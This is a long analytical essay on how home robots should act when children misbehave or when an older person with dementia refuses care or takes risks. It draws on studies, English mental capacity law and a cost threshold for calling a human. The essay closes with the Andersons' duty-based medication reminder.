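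Another objection is that a robot has no standing to punish. When Ben's father tells him that he can't have the engine until tomorrow, Ben minds partly because his father disapproves, and his father will be there at bedtime to make up with him. A robot that takes the toy offers neither disapproval nor reconciliation. This objection applies to penalties for wrongdoing, where someone has to decide that the child deserves them. It doesn't apply to a robot that turns off the television at an agreed time. Like a tablet that switches itself off at seven o'clock, the robot is enforcing a limit that a parent set beforehand and that applies whether or not the child has behaved well.

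A maker can't avoid this by building in a standard penalty, because parents disagree about what a given act deserves. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) reports a survey of 332 American parents with children aged 3 to 12. Each parent watched a video of a young woman losing a guessing game played with a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and imagined their own child behaving the same way. She gave up calmly in some videos and cursed the device, shook it or slammed it down in others.

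Parents who had watched an aggressive version rated their agreement with reprimanding the child at 3.57 on average, and with taking the device away at 3.42, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both averages were not far above the middle of the scale, and the answers varied widely. When these parents described in their own words what they would do, about a quarter mentioned reprimanding or correcting the child, and about a fifth mentioned using the incident to teach something. The type of device made no clear difference. The parents were reacting to an adult actress in an imagined situation, so they may act differently at home. Their answers offer no obvious default for a robot's designer. The same uncertainty would arise if Ben kicked the robot for taking his toy.

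Sending Ben to his room would separate the children, but the robot would then have to watch two rooms. It would also need to know that the other room was safe and that the child was not ill or badly frightened. If it sent Ada instead and she went into the bathroom, where someone had left medicine by the sink, the robot would have put her in more danger than the squabble did. A father who shouts "Go to your room!" up the stairs takes a similar risk, but he knows what is in the bathroom.

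Ben may also refuse to go. In the reminder study, one mother told Xu and colleagues that when the robot announced bedtime, her son answered, "shut up, robot". If a child refuses a robot's order, the robot has to give up, call someone or use force, and its designers should decide in advance which it will do.

Robots have already given orders in schools. *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (Amanda Sharkey, 2016) describes Saya, a robot with a woman's face that taught lessons in Japanese classrooms. Saya could tell a class to be quiet while making an angry face, and primary pupils still said they enjoyed the lesson. A human operator in a control room watched and listened to the class and controlled Saya remotely, so the robot was not judging the noise.

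Sharkey questions whether robots can control children's behaviour or make decisions about it, and whether schools should use them to do so. A robot that replaced the teacher would need to be an authority figure, and she concludes that there are good reasons not to welcome one. She would give a cautious welcome at best to a robot companion, which could leave a human teacher in charge. Her distinction applies well to the home. A robot that repeats the father's rule while he is upstairs is closer to the companion, and one that weighs the evidence and punishes Ben is closer to the teacher. The home is harder than the classroom in one respect, because a school can write down one set of rules for everybody, while Ben and Ada's father made his rule at breakfast and told only one of them.

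### Holding or blocking a child

Ben now lifts the metal engine above Ada's head. The robot could hold his arm or move between them. It would have to predict that he was about to hit her, judge where both children would be half a second later, and control its strength well enough not to hurt either. A mistake could bruise Ben, knock Ada over or leave a child pinned and terrified. Their father can't undo an injury the way he can return a toy. Borenstein and Arkin warn that even a robot tapping someone for attention might seem threatening, or hurt the person by accident.

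The best-known argument about whether robots should discipline children is in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, by Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield. They begin with a robot that warns a child to stop doing something dangerous, which they think would be a natural first step. A robot that can predict the danger could also prevent it physically, by taking matches from the child's hands, standing between her and a fire, or holding her back from a "dangerous or naughty action". They fear that this gradually leads to "authoritarian robotics", in which machines make decisions that constrain children's lives.

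They accept that intervention is sometimes hard to oppose, such as when a robot could stop a child from running into heavy traffic. But they worry that people would have to trust the robot's sensors and its classification of what is dangerous. As an extreme case, they imagine a robot taking doughnuts away from a child to prevent her from becoming obese.

Designers could allow a robot to use force only to prevent serious injury that is about to happen. It would then stop the child at the kerb, because a car may hit her within seconds and there is no time to ask anybody. It would let her keep the doughnut, because obesity takes years and the robot can mention the doughnuts to her parents that evening. It would also have no reason to hold a child who was merely being naughty. A maker could still widen the rule later, but parents and regulators would then have something definite to object to.

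Even under a narrow rule, a robot must tell dangerous scuffles from harmless ones. Dangerous scuffles are rare, so most of its interventions would be mistakes, just as most fall alarms are false. Suppose that Ben and Ada scuffle five times a day, and that one scuffle a year would end in a serious injury. A robot that wrongly grabs a child in 2% of the harmless scuffles would do so about 36 times a year, to prevent one injury at most. These figures are invented, but brothers and sisters do fight far more often than they injure each other.

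Less forceful actions can be right more often because they do less damage when they are wrong. The robot could sound a loud tone, call the father, or put a padded arm between the engine and Ada's head without gripping anyone. Even blocking needs some care, since a robot that stands between a child and the door may trap her in the room with the fire. With matches or a road, a parent can also remove much of the risk in advance by locking the matches away and shutting the gate. (Restraining an adult is a different matter, because an adult may be entitled to take the risk.)

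### Whether children do what a robot tells them

All of this assumes that a child listens to the robot. The clearest evidence that robots can influence children comes from *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), which adapted an experiment that Solomon Asch first ran around 1950. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after they had heard several others give the same plainly wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time.

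Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 British children aged seven to nine. Some did the task alone, while others each sat with three small humanoid robots that answered aloud before the child did. The robots all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who were alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The two groups did not differ significantly when the robots answered correctly, so the robots had not simply distracted the children. In a parallel test with 60 adults, participants conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

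The study was small, and none of the children sat with other children, so it can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than friends do. Vollmer and colleagues also note that the children may have deferred to the robots because an adult experimenter had put them there. The same would apply to a father's robot. But nobody gave the children an order or scolded them. The experiment shows that some children will repeat a robot's mistake about something they can see for themselves, which matters if the robot confidently tells Ben and Ada that Ben started it.

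Children also follow pleasant suggestions readily. In *Physical extracurricular activities in educational child-robot interaction* (2016), 23 children at a daycare centre did learning tasks with a robot. The robot invited one group to take an exercise break, and every child in that group stood beside it and joined in. They even did movements that the robot couldn't do. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, a study of children's trust in a robot, changing the robot's style of encouragement had no significant effect on how often children followed its suggestions, but they followed them so often that there was little room to measure a difference.

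Many children already want to exercise and play games, but discipline asks them to do something unwelcome. There is less evidence on how people respond when a robot asks for that, and it comes largely from studies that were not about children. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a robot or human coach urged people to continue a tedious visual search after they had asked to stop. People obeyed the robot for up to 11 minutes, but they obeyed the human more. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites work by Jois and Wagner, who found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept its authority to punish.

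At home, children soon found that the robot could not enforce its reminders. One child in the reminder study explained why it didn't motivate him much: "After all, it won't hit me... unless it tells my parents." A boy in another family spent most of his time on his iPad upstairs in his room instead of in the living room, possibly to avoid the robot's reminders about screen time. His parent concluded that the robot would work well for reminders a child was basically willing to follow, but would be useless for those a child wanted to get around.

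That answer bears on the fear that children brought up with such robots will learn to obey machines. This child was obeying his parents, and the robot mattered only as a possible link to them. The conformity experiment is more worrying, because those children went along with robots that could do nothing to them. A robot may therefore have the most influence when nobody is watching for it, as when it gets a fact wrong, and the least when a parent is relying on it to enforce bedtime. No study here followed children long enough to show whether obeying a robot becomes a habit. A designer can reduce the risk by having the robot say whose rule it is repeating ("Your dad says no snatching") and invite the child to check with him.

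Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents to make reminders more effective, but warn that this could change family roles and affect privacy. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a serious privacy problem, in which a child may confide in a robot, as she would in a friend, that a parent is hurting her. A robot that reports everything to the parents could tell that parent what she said.

### Parents and children want different things from it

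Disputes over who sets the robot's rules arose quickly in another family study, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026). The study enrolled 14 families with a child between 9 and 12, and ten of them hosted a small talking robot for about a week. The robot asked children about their school day and helped them get ready in the morning.

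When one family tried an early version of the robot, the father asked whether he could stop it from answering his daughter's homework questions. She begged him not to. The robot replied that it could not turn off its ability to answer, and suggested that he encourage her to try the work alone first and ask for help only if she needed it. In another family, a girl hoped that the robot would tell her when a sum needed correcting, and her father immediately said he would tell it not to do her homework.

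The father couldn't have the rule he asked for because the software had no setting for it, though the robot's compromise sounds sensible and many parents might choose it. Xu and colleagues recommend letting families configure the help a robot gives. This seems essential for discipline, because a robot that proposes its own policy when a parent and child disagree is no longer relaying the parent's rule. The consistency that parents liked would then come from following the manufacturer's rule.

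A robot that disciplines children, for example by confiscating toys, may also lose the goodwill that made its reminders work. Several parents in this study, too, found that their children responded better to the robot than to them, and one parent thought this was because it was a neutral third party. One family warned that the robot should be friendly and not like another parent giving instructions. One child told the robot that it was a new best friend, like a sibling to talk to who wasn't annoying. In a home where the parents pushed the activities hardest, the children compared the activities to chores.

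In four of the ten families, brothers and sisters also sometimes fought over the robot itself. The robot can hardly act as a neutral judge in such a fight, since it is the toy they both want.

These families had already helped to design the robot, and most were comfortably off, so other families might like it less. A week is also a short time to judge how a robot affects a family. One father made the same point when he saw how attached his child had become, and asked what would happen after a year.

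### What a parent can delegate

The father can pass on only powers that he has, and the law may let a carer do less than a parent. For example, the Children Act 2004 left parents in England a defence of "reasonable punishment" against a charge of common assault for smacking a child, but not against charges for more serious injury. England's statutory rules for nurseries and registered childminders forbid physical punishment, even with a parent's permission. In March 2022, Wales removed the reasonable punishment defence for parents and for anyone acting in a parent's place.

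Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, so the rules don't settle what a robot may do, but they make it hard to argue that a father should be able to give a machine a power he couldn't give a trained childminder. In Wales, he doesn't have that power himself. If a robot smacked Ben on his father's instructions, there would also be nobody on the spot who could judge whether the punishment was reasonable, which the English defence depends on.

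The rules on smacking barely cover taking away toys or screens. Parents routinely let babysitters turn off the television or put a toy away, and these rules wouldn't stop a father from asking a robot to do the same. The argument against letting the robot choose penalties is that it lacks information about the quarrel, which would still be true if the law allowed every penalty short of a smack.

England's rules for childcare providers also separate punishment from protection. A carer who physically intervenes to avert an immediate danger of injury has not used corporal punishment, and the rules allow physical intervention to manage a child's behaviour only if it is absolutely necessary. The danger rule would suit a robot better than the behaviour rule, because the robot does not know the child well enough to judge what is absolutely necessary. Under the danger rule alone, the robot could put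 its arm between the fire engine and Ada's head. Once Ben lowered the engine, the robot would have to move away and could not hold him as a punishment.

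## Care decisions when an older person refuses or is at risk

An adult may be entitled to refuse help that a parent could insist that a child accept. Suppose Joan, who is 81 and has early dementia, lives alone with a care robot. Her son Peter, who lives an hour away, pays for it. One day in November she refuses her morning tablet. At noon she wants to prune a climbing rose from a stepladder. At dusk she puts on her coat to collect her children from school, although they are in their fifties.

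In each case, the robot could remind Joan, try to persuade her, delay her, block her or tell someone else. Which of these it may do depends largely on whether Joan can make that particular decision herself. She may well be able to decide about the tablet and the ladder but not about the walk to the school.

### How a human assesses decision-making capacity

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who doubts Joan's capacity must assess it for a particular decision at a particular time. She lacks capacity for that decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice.

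A nurse assessing whether Joan is able to make the decision to refuse her tablet might explain that it removes fluid her heart can't clear, and that she may become breathless without it. The nurse would then ask Joan what she thinks would happen if she skipped it. Joan might answer that she knows all this, but she is catching a bus at ten and the tablet would make her need the toilet all morning. That answer shows she has weighed the information. If she insists that she has no heart trouble and that the nurse has confused her with her sister, she may be unable to use the information. Forgetting the conversation by lunchtime would not matter if she remembered it long enough to choose.

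The nurse must also take all practicable steps to help Joan decide, such as finding her hearing aid or turning off the radio.

Capacity varies by decision because some decisions involve more information than others. Joan may be able to choose her lunch but not to compare two heart operations. Capacity also varies by hour because many people with dementia become more confused late in the day, and an infection, poor sleep or a new medicine can confuse someone temporarily. If the decision can safely be delayed, a carer should usually wait until Joan is thinking more clearly.

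Everyday care rarely involves a formal assessment. The Act protects a carer who takes reasonable steps to find out whether Joan has capacity, reasonably believes that she lacks it, and acts in her best interests. Professionals usually assess capacity for serious decisions, and the Court of Protection can settle disputes.

There is reason not to accept a robot's belief about Joan's capacity, even if the law accepts a home carer's reasonable belief. The robot hears her talk all day, while a carer may see her for half an hour, but fluent conversation is a poor guide to capacity. Some people with dementia chat easily and agree with everything without weighing any of it, and someone who has lost her speech after a stroke may understand every word. A human assessor tries another question, draws a picture or comes back later, and sees whether it helps. The robot may even cause the apparent confusion,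 if Joan can't make out its voice.

The robot's software may also rely on labels to assess people, as GPT-3.5 did in Azeem and colleagues' tests. The word "dementia" in its notes could lead it to rate Joan as less capable before she has said anything.

Even a fairly accurate robot would often override refusals that a person had the capacity to make. Suppose Joan refuses something 100 times and lacks capacity on 10 of those occasions. A robot that judges capacity correctly nine times in ten would recognise 9 of those 10, but it would also misjudge 9 of the 90 refusals she had the capacity to make. Half of the 18 refusals it overrode would be decisions she was entitled to make. These figures are invented, and none of the studies below tested whether a robot can judge capacity.

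If Peter overrules his mother, Joan, someone can ask him why he thought she couldn't decide and what he did to help her decide. Nobody can learn either from a robot's confidence score. But the robot can help a person assess her. If Joan agrees, it could record what she refuses and when. A nurse who sees from the record that Joan thinks most clearly before noon could then visit at ten.

### A refused medicine

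A reminder does little harm if Joan forgot her tablet. But if she has already taken it and the robot failed to notice, repeated reminders can be dangerous because they could lead her to take a second dose. The robot could also make the opposite mistake and assume she has taken a tablet when she hasn't. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) warns that a record of someone getting out a medicine may be mistaken for proof that they swallowed it.

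If Joan says no, the robot can ask why and explain what the tablet does. How hard it should then try to persuade her depends partly on what the people around her expect. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied the views of 23 people at one nursing home on a planned robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

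Every group agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, even when it would do her good. All the groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her before accepting the refusal. A relative said it should "motivate but not decide". One therapist said staff always try at least twice and sometimes sense that two more sentences might work, but doubted a robot could pick up on this. Missing one therapy session is usually less serious than missing some medicines, so people might want a robot to press harder about a heart tablet. But encouraging Joan first and then accepting her answer would still suit her refusal if she has capacity.

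Delay may work better than persuasion. Joan objects to taking the tablet before a bus journey, so the robot could offer it again when she gets home. It should not work out for itself how long a medicine can wait, because some drugs, including some for Parkinson's disease, need precise timing. A doctor or pharmacist has to set the limits for each medicine and say how much a missed dose matters. A reminder robot described by AZoRobotics takes the importance of the dose into account before it backs off.

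The therapists Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed wanted the robot to tell them about refusals so they could step in. This is more delicate at home, because Joan decides who hears about her health while she has capacity. Even in the nursing home, one resident expected the robot to keep what they told it confidential, while caregivers wanted it to pass on information about residents' physical and mental condition. Joan and the robot's installer could settle this in advance, on a morning when she is thinking clearly, by listing which missed medicines the robot will report and to whom.

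Blocking has no exact equivalent when Joan refuses a tablet. To override her refusal, the robot would have to hold her and put the tablet in her mouth, hide it in her porridge, or refuse to bring breakfast until she took it. With few exceptions, mainly under mental health law, nobody in England may give an adult treatment that she has the capacity to refuse. If she lacks capacity, the carer must reasonably believe that the treatment is in her best interests. The carer must also reasonably believe that any force is necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Holding down an 81-year-old to give her one tablet that could wait until the afternoon would not meet that standard.

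Members of the public also object to force, and more so when a robot uses it. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked people to judge a story set in 2035. A doctor tells a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, but the patient refuses. The nurse knows the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either gives it by force or respects the refusal. Some participants read about a human nurse and others about a robot.

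In the first experiment, 135 people at a Finnish library rated nurses' actions on a seven-point scale of moral approval. They rated a robot that used force about one point lower than a human who did the same, but rated the two about equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Three further experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 participants, found the same pattern. In one of them, the gap was 0.58 points for nurses described as competent and 0.68 points for those described as incompetent, so people were not simply assuming that the robot was bad at its job. The gap also appeared whether the patient lived or died afterwards, and whether the doctor was a human or an AI.

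Laakasuo and colleagues also read the story to 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought force would be worse from a human, who would know what it meant. Others said a human nurse could at least ask the doctor about the order and explain it to the patient.

These results don't show what people would think if the patient might die without the medicine, because force is easy to condemn when the medicine is not absolutely necessary. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems found that people's ratings depended on how serious the patient's condition was and whether the robot only repeated its request or gave the medicine by force.

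A robot that accepts a refusal may also lose some of the patient's confidence. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 524 people to one of eight versions of a story about a patient who refuses medicine. Participants saw a human or robot that respected the refusal as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one that put the patient's health first. A maker that wants its robot to seem reliable could therefore be tempted to make it insist that patients take their medicine.

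Devices already on the market act without permission in much smaller ways, for example by recording a dose automatically. The researchers You and Zhou tested how much of this people will accept, using a system that recognised a medicine and recorded that the person had taken it. One version asked the user to confirm before recording, a second recorded automatically but offered an undo button, and a third recorded automatically with no routine way to undo.

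In a study by You and Zhou, 32 of the 53 people recruited tried all three versions. Seventeen of those 32 people preferred the version with undo, 12 preferred confirmation and 3 preferred full automation. Full automation interrupted people least but scored lowest for autonomy and control, at 3.14 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for confirmation and 4.01 for undo.

Of the 11 older adults whom You and Zhou interviewed, five preferred full automation, three preferred being able to undo actions afterwards, and three preferred to confirm actions first. People with a poor memory, weak eyesight or shaky hands found repeated confirmation a burden. But three of the five who preferred full automation still wanted to make the final decision about unusual events, such as a wrong medicine or a changed prescription. Those who preferred confirmation worried mainly about constant monitoring and where their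 data went.

A maker that chose one setting for everyone would therefore fail many of the people who most need the help. The experiment used placebos and empty containers, and nobody in it was refusing medicine. The undo button corrected a record, but it could not reverse a dose that Joan had already swallowed. Its popularity is a reason to let a robot record a dose before asking, but not to let it give one.

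### An activity that the family thinks unsafe

Joan is at her best by noon. She tells the robot that she might fall from the ladder, that a friend broke a hip that way and never came home from hospital, and that she has pruned this rose for 40 years. Peter has told her not to.

Joan has understood the risk and weighed it, so the decision is hers, even if it is unwise. Peter has no power to forbid it. Even if she had appointed him as her attorney for health and welfare, he could make only those decisions she lacked the capacity to make herself.

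The robot can remind her that the ground is wet and suggest that she keep her phone in her pocket. It can also try to persuade her to wait until her neighbour is free to hold the ladder, which would lower the risk and still get the rose pruned. If she says no, the robot should stop trying to persuade her, because she already knows everything it could tell her.

The robot could also refuse to fetch the ladder from the shed. A paid carer might refuse because she was afraid of being hurt or blamed. The robot has no such fears, so its refusal would carry out a choice made by either the manufacturer or Peter. Joan could still use the ladder if she can carry it herself, but not if she depends on the robot to move anything heavy. A manufacturer could reasonably announce before the sale that its robots will not handle ladders for anyone. It is different if Peter adds the rule later, for his mother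 alone and against her wishes.

If the robot told Peter that Joan was on the ladder, it would be reporting a lawful decision to someone who has no say in it, and Joan may start hiding things from the robot. She might still want it to call him if she fell, and the robot can ask her about that before she climbs.

Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, use a drawer of kitchen knives to show how much the right response depends on the person. A carer should put the knives out of a small child's reach, but should not leap on an older person who opens the drawer, unless doctors have found the person severely suicidal. They add that someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home may find even a warning inappropriate and irritating. In each case, a camera would show much the same scene of a hand reaching into a drawer.

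### A person with dementia who starts to leave the house

At five o'clock Joan says that the children will be waiting at the school gate. A human carer who talked to her would probably conclude that she lacks capacity to decide about this walk, since she can't make use of the fact that her children have grown up. The carer would then have to choose what is best for her, taking her wishes into account, and that may still be to let her go out.

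A true reminder can make things worse. If the robot tells Joan that her children are over 50, she may be frightened or think it is lying. It would do better to say that it is dark and cold outside. It could also suggest a cup of tea or a call to Peter to persuade her to stay.

The robot could also tell her that another parent has collected the children, which might calm her at once. Human carers disagree about such lies. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications, some of which suggest that the risk of deception is especially high when a robot resembles a person or an animal and the user has dementia. Also, if Joan catches the robot lying about the children, she has less reason to believe what it tells her about her tablets.

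The robot could delay Joan by asking her to find her gloves, or to wait for her neighbour so that they can walk together. She may agree, and after ten minutes she may no longer want to go. But if the robot hides her keys while she looks for the gloves, it is using a trick to block her from leaving.

Blocking Joan from leaving counts as restraint. The Mental Capacity Act defines restraint as using or threatening force to make someone do something they resist, or restricting their freedom of movement whether or not they resist. A locked front door can be restraint even if Joan never objects to it. The conditions for forcing her to take medicine apply here too, and the carer must also consider whether something less restrictive would work.

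A carer might meet these conditions by standing in the doorway for ten minutes until the neighbour arrived, if the house was on a busy, icy road. Locking Joan in every evening all winter would be much harder to justify, and would trap her if there was a fire. If the arrangement deprives Joan of her liberty, the Act's ordinary protection for carers no longer covers it. In a private home, the authority to do this normally has to come from the Court of Protection, so Peter can't authorise it by changing a setting on the robot.

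Letting Joan out and telling somebody is less restrictive than locking the door. The neighbour could walk her around the block, which may be all she needs. Sharkey and Sharkey expect that robots will be able to follow a person outdoors and report where she is. That would leave Joan more freedom than a lock, but it would take away some of her privacy, and the robot might not be able to stop her from slipping.

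Zhong and Schmiedel's participants stopped agreeing when they discussed a similar decision, whether residents could return from therapy without the robot. One resident didn't want to have to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. Caregivers worried that some residents couldn't judge the danger and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards. One caregiver said that in such cases safety comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that designers look for ways to keep residents safe while preserving their sense of independence.

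They also describe an earlier study in which older people and carers discussed conflicts between values in focus groups. Those participants also put autonomy first, except where safety was at risk. That exception is very broad, because nearly every argument about restraining an older person is about safety. A robot programmed to respect autonomy "unless there is a safety risk" would leave Joan free to make only minor choices, such as which television programme to watch. The Mental Capacity Act is more precise, because it makes restraint depend on whether she can make the decision herself, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether something milder would prevent it.

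### "Authoritarian robotics" and the freedom to stay at home

The Sharkeys warn that both older people and children could face "authoritarian robotics", a gradual slide from preventing accidents to controlling people's lives. A robot allowed to stop a woman from walking into traffic might end up taking away her bottle of alcohol so that she won't get drunk and fall. The Sharkeys argue that programmers cannot foresee enough dangerous situations and that robots are poor at predicting what people intend to do.

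A mistake of this kind harms an adult more than a child, who would have been under someone's control anyway. Sharkey and Sharkey write that a robot restraining an older person or keeping her out of certain places could be equivalent to imprisoning her at home without trial. They want to prevent technology from quietly bypassing the legal procedures that already exist for restricting a person's liberty.

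One answer is that restrictions need not spread from traffic to alcohol, because the law treats the two differently. A woman with capacity may drink in her own home. But the law can only help if someone notices what the robot is doing, and a family could easily keep adding restrictions. Peter adds the ladder to the list of dangers after a near miss, and the stove after a scorched pan. He seldom has a reason to take anything off the list, since every quiet week seems to show that it is working. A human carer who had to hold the front door shut every evening would probably complain or ask for advice, but a robot could do it for months without anyone discussing it. Designers could make each restriction expire after a few weeks unless a human reviews it with Joan and renews it.

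A more basic reply is that a robot may make an older person freer overall. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves say that robots could give people with dementia more independence and keep them out of institutions for longer. If Peter decides that his mother, Joan, can't safely live alone, she may have to move to a care home. She would have no rose to prune there, and the front door might be locked all day. She could reasonably accept a robot that sometimes stops her at the door after dark if it lets her keep her house and garden.

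This reply justifies only the restrictions that keep her at home. It might justify a restriction on using the door on icy evenings, but not one on a glass of whisky that has never caused any trouble. It also depends on the robot working. Leineweber and colleagues found in the literature that robots may make older people less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology, which causes serious difficulties when a robot malfunctions. If Joan can live alone only because a robot watches the stove, she is unsafe when it breaks down.

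The evidence on whether robots lead to more or less restraint comes from Japanese nursing homes. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that homes used restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers as they adopted robots. Their data came from surveys in 2020 and 2022 that 265 homes answered, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. Their summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, links both improvements especially to monitoring robots, a category that includes bed sensors, which are far simpler than a robot that could stand in a doorway.

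A likely explanation is that when a sensor alerts staff that a resident is getting out of bed, they can go and help him, so they have less reason to restrain him with a rail or belt. But the study shows an association and does not prove that the robots were the cause. Homes that doubled their monitoring robots also had about 1.2 more carers or nurses on average, and more staff could reduce restraint without any robots. Well-managed homes may also be quicker both to buy new equipment and to stop using restraints.

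Robots that helped residents move around were associated with more falls. Lee and colleagues suggest that problems can arise when frail residents use new technology to become more mobile. A family could have to weigh the same risk at home, because a robot that helps Joan walk more may also give her more chances to fall.

The kind of sensor that helps a staffed nursing home remove its restraints could lead a worried son to install a lock, because a private home may have nobody close enough to help in time. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Japanese government sets minimum ratios of staff to residents in nursing homes, so a sensor's alert reaches people who are paid to respond. When a resident gets up at two in the morning, a carer can walk down the corridor. In Joan's house, the alert wakes Peter, who is an hour away. If the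 neighbour is out too, the robot can only keep talking to Joan, block the door or let her go.

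## When a robot should call a human, and whom

If the robot wakes Peter at two in the morning, he loses a night's sleep, but failing to wake him could do his mother, Joan, far more harm. The robot can't be certain whether she is in danger, so it will sometimes wake him needlessly or fail to wake him when she needs help. A simple rule compares how bad these two mistakes are and helps to show whether Peter is the right person to call.

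### A threshold for calling

Let p be the probability that Joan is in real danger, L the harm that a call would avert if she is, and c the cost of a needless call. If the robot stays silent, its expected cost is pL. If it calls, the call is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. The robot should call when silence would cost more:

pL > (1 − p)c

Adding pc to both sides gives p(L + c) > c, so the robot should call when:

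p > c/(c + L)

If L is 99 times c, the threshold is 1%. A robot at that threshold is right to call, even though 99 in 100 such calls would be needless.

L is the harm that a call would avert, which may be much less than the harm Joan faces. If she has stopped breathing, Peter can do almost nothing from an hour away, while an ambulance crew might save her. If she is cold and confused in the hallway, a neighbour with a key can help more than Peter or an ambulance crew. So the robot has to work out L and c separately for each person it could call.

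The robot can also ask Joan first. This is easy to do, and her answer changes p. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 thuds the robot hears at night are serious falls. Then p is 2%, so under the rule the robot calls every time, and 980 of those calls are needless. Now suppose that it asks "Are you okay?" before calling. Joan says she is fine 95% of the time when she is, and 10% of the time when she is badly hurt.

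Silence then follows 18 serious falls and 49 harmless thuds, so p rises to about 27%. A reassuring answer follows 2 serious falls and 931 harmless thuds, so p drops to about 0.2%, which is below the threshold. If c is 1 and L is 99, calling every time gives a total loss of 980. Calling only after silence reduces the loss to 247, with 49 from the needless calls and 198 from the two missed falls. These figures are invented and leave out the harm done by waiting for an answer, but they show why a robot should usually ask first. The two missed falls are a reason to ask again a few minutes later.

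### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on p being well calibrated, meaning that when the robot estimates a 2% chance of danger, the danger is real about 2% of the time. If it estimates 2% when the true chance is 0.2%, it will wake Peter 500 times for each real emergency. If it estimates 0.2% when the true chance is 2%, it will not call him, even though one in 50 of those moments is an emergency.

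Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. If 1% of a certain kind of moment were dangerous, a tester who reviewed 300 such moments would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding no danger. Some systems give no probability at all, such as Junca and Junca's fall monitor, whose model output only yes or no. Even a known probability can fall very close to the threshold. About 1 in 106 of the hypothetical fall detector's alarms was real, just too few to justify a call at a 1% threshold.

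Repeated false alarms also make people respond more slowly or stop responding, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Suppose each needless call makes Peter one percentage point less likely to answer when his mother has her next real emergency. With L at 99, that adds about 1 to the harm of a needless call, doubling it, so the threshold rises to about 2%. A robot that ignores how each call affects later ones will therefore call too often.

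The hardest problem is measuring the harms on one scale. A needless call wakes Peter and intrudes on Joan's privacy, while a missed emergency may leave her with a broken hip or kill her. Someone has to decide how many disturbed nights are as bad as a broken hip. If Peter decides, he may give his mother's privacy almost no weight without noticing.

### A medication reminder that learned when to notify

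In their EthEl project, short for ethical elder care robot, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to score several duties separately instead of using a single scale. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a first version on Nao, a small humanoid robot, that could walk to a patient, bring a medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer. A fuller version, which would make rounds in an assisted-living home and run errands, was still a plan.

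The overseer, usually a doctor, gives the robot five pieces of information about each medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could follow from missing it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest good it could do
- how long it would take to lose that benefit

The robot scores each possible action by how far it meets or violates three duties: to prevent harm, to do the patient good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The scores change as the hours pass. The robot reminds the patient when reminding scores better than waiting, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Reminding too often or notifying too soon counts as a violation of autonomy.

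The Andersons had a program derive the rule for balancing the duties from cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains the method in a more general form. Each case has two actions, each scored on every duty, and the ethicists say which action is right. The program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. It starts with a principle that accepts every choice, then raises the minimum differences required until the principle rejects every wrong choice and still accepts every right one. If one set of minimums can't do both, the program adds an alternative set.

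In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) use numbers to work through one of the Andersons' cases. A robot reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, but he doesn't want to take it at that time. The robot must decide whether to notify the overseer.

| Action | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
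| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons take "don't notify" to be right. It does 2 points worse than notifying on doing good and 4 points better on autonomy.

In a second case, which is invented, missing the medicine is dangerous. Notifying scores +1, +1 and −2, staying silent scores −1, −1 and +2, and the ethicists say that the robot should notify. A principle that always favoured autonomy would get this case wrong. The program could instead learn that an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on preventing harm or, failing that, if it is no more than 1 point worse on harm and no more than 3 points worse on autonomy. This principle gives the right answer in both cases, and if someone asks for a reason, the robot can cite the case behind each part of the principle.

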